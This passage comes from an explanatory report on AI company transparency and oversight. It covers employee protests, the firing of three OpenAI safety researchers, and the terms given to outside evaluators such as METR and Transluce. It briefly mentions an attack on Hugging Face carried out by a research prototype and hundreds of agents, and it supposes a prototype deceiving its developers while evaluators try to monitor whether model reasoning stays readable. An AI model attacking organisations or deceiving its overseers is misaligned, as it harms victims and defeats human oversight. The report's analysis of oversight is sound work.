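Companies could at least publish their whistleblowing policies, so that outsiders could check whether staff have a safe way to complain. When the Future of Life Institute graded seven companies in July 2025, only OpenAI had published its full policy, which it did after the scandal over its exit agreements. Other companies may have published theirs since. SB 53 requires companies to notify covered employees of their rights, but not to publish their internal policies.

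### The letter, the resignation and the coalition

Employees began to speak more openly after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. That month, more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced AI so that safety research could catch up. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI researcher, had coined the term "pacing", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes her putting the final count at 1,386, which she guessed was 8–10% of all employees at frontier developers.

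On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He revealed no secrets. One colleague wrote in a group chat that his criticism was what they had all been saying and was "just public-facing now", according to a New York Times report republished by The Irish Times. Other employees then gave their views under their own names. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

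The report by METR staff and Redwood's chief scientist on the Hugging Face attack had a good deal to do with Coxon's decision. It had come out thirteen days before, and he described it as a shock. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, credits the report with laying the groundwork for the first national panic over AI safety. OpenAI had allowed the investigation, and within two weeks its findings had helped turn employees against the pace of the whole industry. Other companies will have noticed this when deciding how much access to give investigators.

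Two days after Coxon resigned, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. It aims to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments" and encourages those who stay to think about how to use their leverage. Unlike someone who resigns, a group can negotiate over commitments. It is unclear whether the coalition has won any specific change.

### The September pledges

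On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower progress and pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match this, and said evaluators would have "employee-like access". Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, one principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

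The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the accord's auditor clause as a pledge to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". This pledge is much easier to satisfy than Altman's promise, because a company could comply by hiring an auditor and showing it a few documents.

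California had already considered making such reviews compulsory. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits starting in 2030, and the California State Assembly committee's analysis lists their removal among the changes made to address opposition. A year later, companies were promising similar reviews on terms they would negotiate themselves.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

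Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation. Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's investigation of the attack and written an internal proposal that companies should not build models whose reasoning people can't read.

The dismissals followed a leak inquiry. On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused". Within weeks the company opened an investigation, and security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief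 scientist at Redwood Research. A week later OpenAI called the three into separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them.

OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company said there had been a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that each of them had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. The company said it generally keeps individual employment matters private.

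All three researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. He said he had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from it first. Korbak said the only reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR. Wang said OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to that inbox for her work, had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and reported the mistake immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

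Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three also deny being the source of The Information's story and say they talked to board members and senior executives about their outside contacts. Greenblatt, whom OpenAI's investigators had named as the suspected leaker, denies it too. Balesni wrote on X that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above the company's near-term interests, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*.

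Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without risking a lawsuit or revealing the secret it is trying to protect. The researchers can't prove what was in messages that no longer exist, although Korbak says disappearing messages are a normal security precaution in Silicon Valley. If OpenAI did refuse to give the three employees a written reason, that counts somewhat against it, because a wish for privacy explains why it told the public so little but not why it would refuse the employees themselves.

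The researchers were probably covered employees under SB 53, but the law doesn't protect conversations with METR or Redwood, the conversations OpenAI apparently objected to. Balesni also took his proposal to a board member and a senior executive. Doing so might count as a protected report if he had reasonable cause to think that unreadable models posed a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. He would still have to show that the report contributed to his dismissal. It is unclear whether any of the three has brought a claim.

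The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise on outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor its models and keep talking openly with other safety researchers. They also wanted clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. An internal OpenAI memo "strongly" agreed with their recommendations. Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. He is not a neutral witness, but a careful employee who had read only OpenAI's statements wouldn't know which conversations were safe.

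### What the evaluators actually got

Anthropic was the first to act, announcing on 15 October that it had begun giving METR "employee-like access". Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story carried by CNA.

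On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the terms of the agreements, and Transluce published its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with office space, company hardware and roughly the same systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams; no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No veto on findings about risks; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
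| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, including unreleased ones, with training data and monitoring records | Redactions, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable; claims based on talks with employees need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including versions of the model saved during training | After OpenAI has redacted confidential information |
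| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and selected alignment tests | Redactions; no published results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings made public |

(Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.)

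OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself wrote that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access", and an organisation about to work inside OpenAI has no obvious reason to belittle the deal. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) found a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

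Employees also can't speak freely to the assessors. If someone OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

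These rules provide the clarity the dismissed researchers requested, though probably not in the way they hoped. Anthropic, by contrast, told its staff they should share information with METR unless it belonged to a restricted category.

The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models may be the most serious restriction. The research prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was such a model. If Transluce discovered that a similar prototype was deceiving its developers, it could not tell the public, though it would send its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will also publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions.

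Anthropic's arrangement also has an important gap. The things METR can't see include model architecture, and Balesni and Korbak were worried about new architectures that would hide a model's reasoning. METR can still notice if a model's reasoning becomes harder to read, but it might have trouble explaining why. Anthropic gives other evaluators less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of the company's August risk report, needs permission to publish.

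### Does pressure change what companies disclose?

A company that discloses something after a protest may have planned to disclose it anyway. Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, followed press questions but also coincided with the launch of the Preview version. The release schedule explains the timing at least as well as the press questions do.

In one of the cases below, campaigners got almost nothing. "Published" means the public received new information, "Speech" means people gained more freedom to talk, and "Intent" means the company has only promised or arranged something.

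| Demand and source | Response | Delay | Rival explanation | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop silencing former staff (departing OpenAI employees and the press, May 2024) | OpenAI dropped the ban on criticism | 6 days from the first report | The terms might have failed in court | Speech |
| Name Gemini's outside testers and set a timetable for reports (60 British parliamentarians, August 2025) | Google named three organisations but set no timetable | Days at most; about five months after reporters first asked | TIME was asking the same questions | Published, in part |
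| Explain the missing safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex (the Midas Project, February 2026) | OpenAI rejected the complaint but called its framework's wording ambiguous | Not applicable | OpenAI had to defend itself against a possible legal case | Almost nothing |
| Let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack (Greenblatt in public, OpenAI staff internally, summer 2026) | METR and Redwood published a 91-page analysis | 36 days from OpenAI's admission | Hugging Face had already announced the attack | Published |
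| Slow down AI development (Anthropic staff and others, July to September 2026) | Anthropic gave METR employee-like access | 33 days from the pledge | METR was already studying Anthropic's internal data; the White House accord | Access, with METR free to publish its findings |
| Keep the promise on evaluators (the three dismissed researchers, October 2026) | OpenAI signed four narrower agreements | Nearly six weeks from the letter; 65 days from Altman's pledge | Contracts were already under negotiation; the White House accord | Intent |

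The change to OpenAI's exit agreements is the clearest success of employee and public pressure. OpenAI abandoned a long-standing clause within a week, and no new law or product launch explains why. The concession was also easy to make, because the company gave up a threat it said it had never carried out and did not have to publish any safety information. It still helped later disclosure, because Saunders could describe the agreements to the Senate and the "Right to Warn" signatories could criticise OpenAI with less fear of losing their shares.

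The Hugging Face investigation produced far more information. Greenblatt had publicly urged an inquiry, and METR then hired him to help conduct it. Inside OpenAI, Korbak pressed for broader access, while Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. OpenAI would probably have published something even without pressure, since the victim had already announced the attack. Pressure seems more likely to have affected who investigated and how much they saw, which determined whether the public learned that about 700 agents had taken part.

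The evaluator agreements are harder to credit to employees. METR began its study of Anthropic's internal data on 12 August, almost four weeks before Coxon resigned, so the company was already becoming more open. The "Pacing the Frontier" signatories had also asked for slower development rather than outside evaluators, and Reuters describes evaluators as a guardrail that companies were promoting to avoid slowing down. Anthropic did pause some releases at the end of November, but it brought in outside evaluators first, and they were a smaller concession.

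OpenAI attributes its agreements to the accord, which it said they "support", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The agreements are unlikely to be a reaction to California's lawsuit, although OpenAI announced them on the day the state sued. OpenAI had said on 9 October that it was finalising contracts, and Transluce's announcement is dated 13 November, three days before the lawsuit. Public criticism may have discouraged OpenAI from abandoning the plan, but it didn't secure the access that Altman had promised.

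Six well-publicised cases are a biased sample, because journalists rarely hear about employees who ask for a report to be published and are politely refused. The assessors will provide more useful evidence. Transluce's six weeks as an embedded assessor at OpenAI end around mid-January 2027, and its list of refused requests should give outsiders their first detailed record of what the company would not let such an assessor see.
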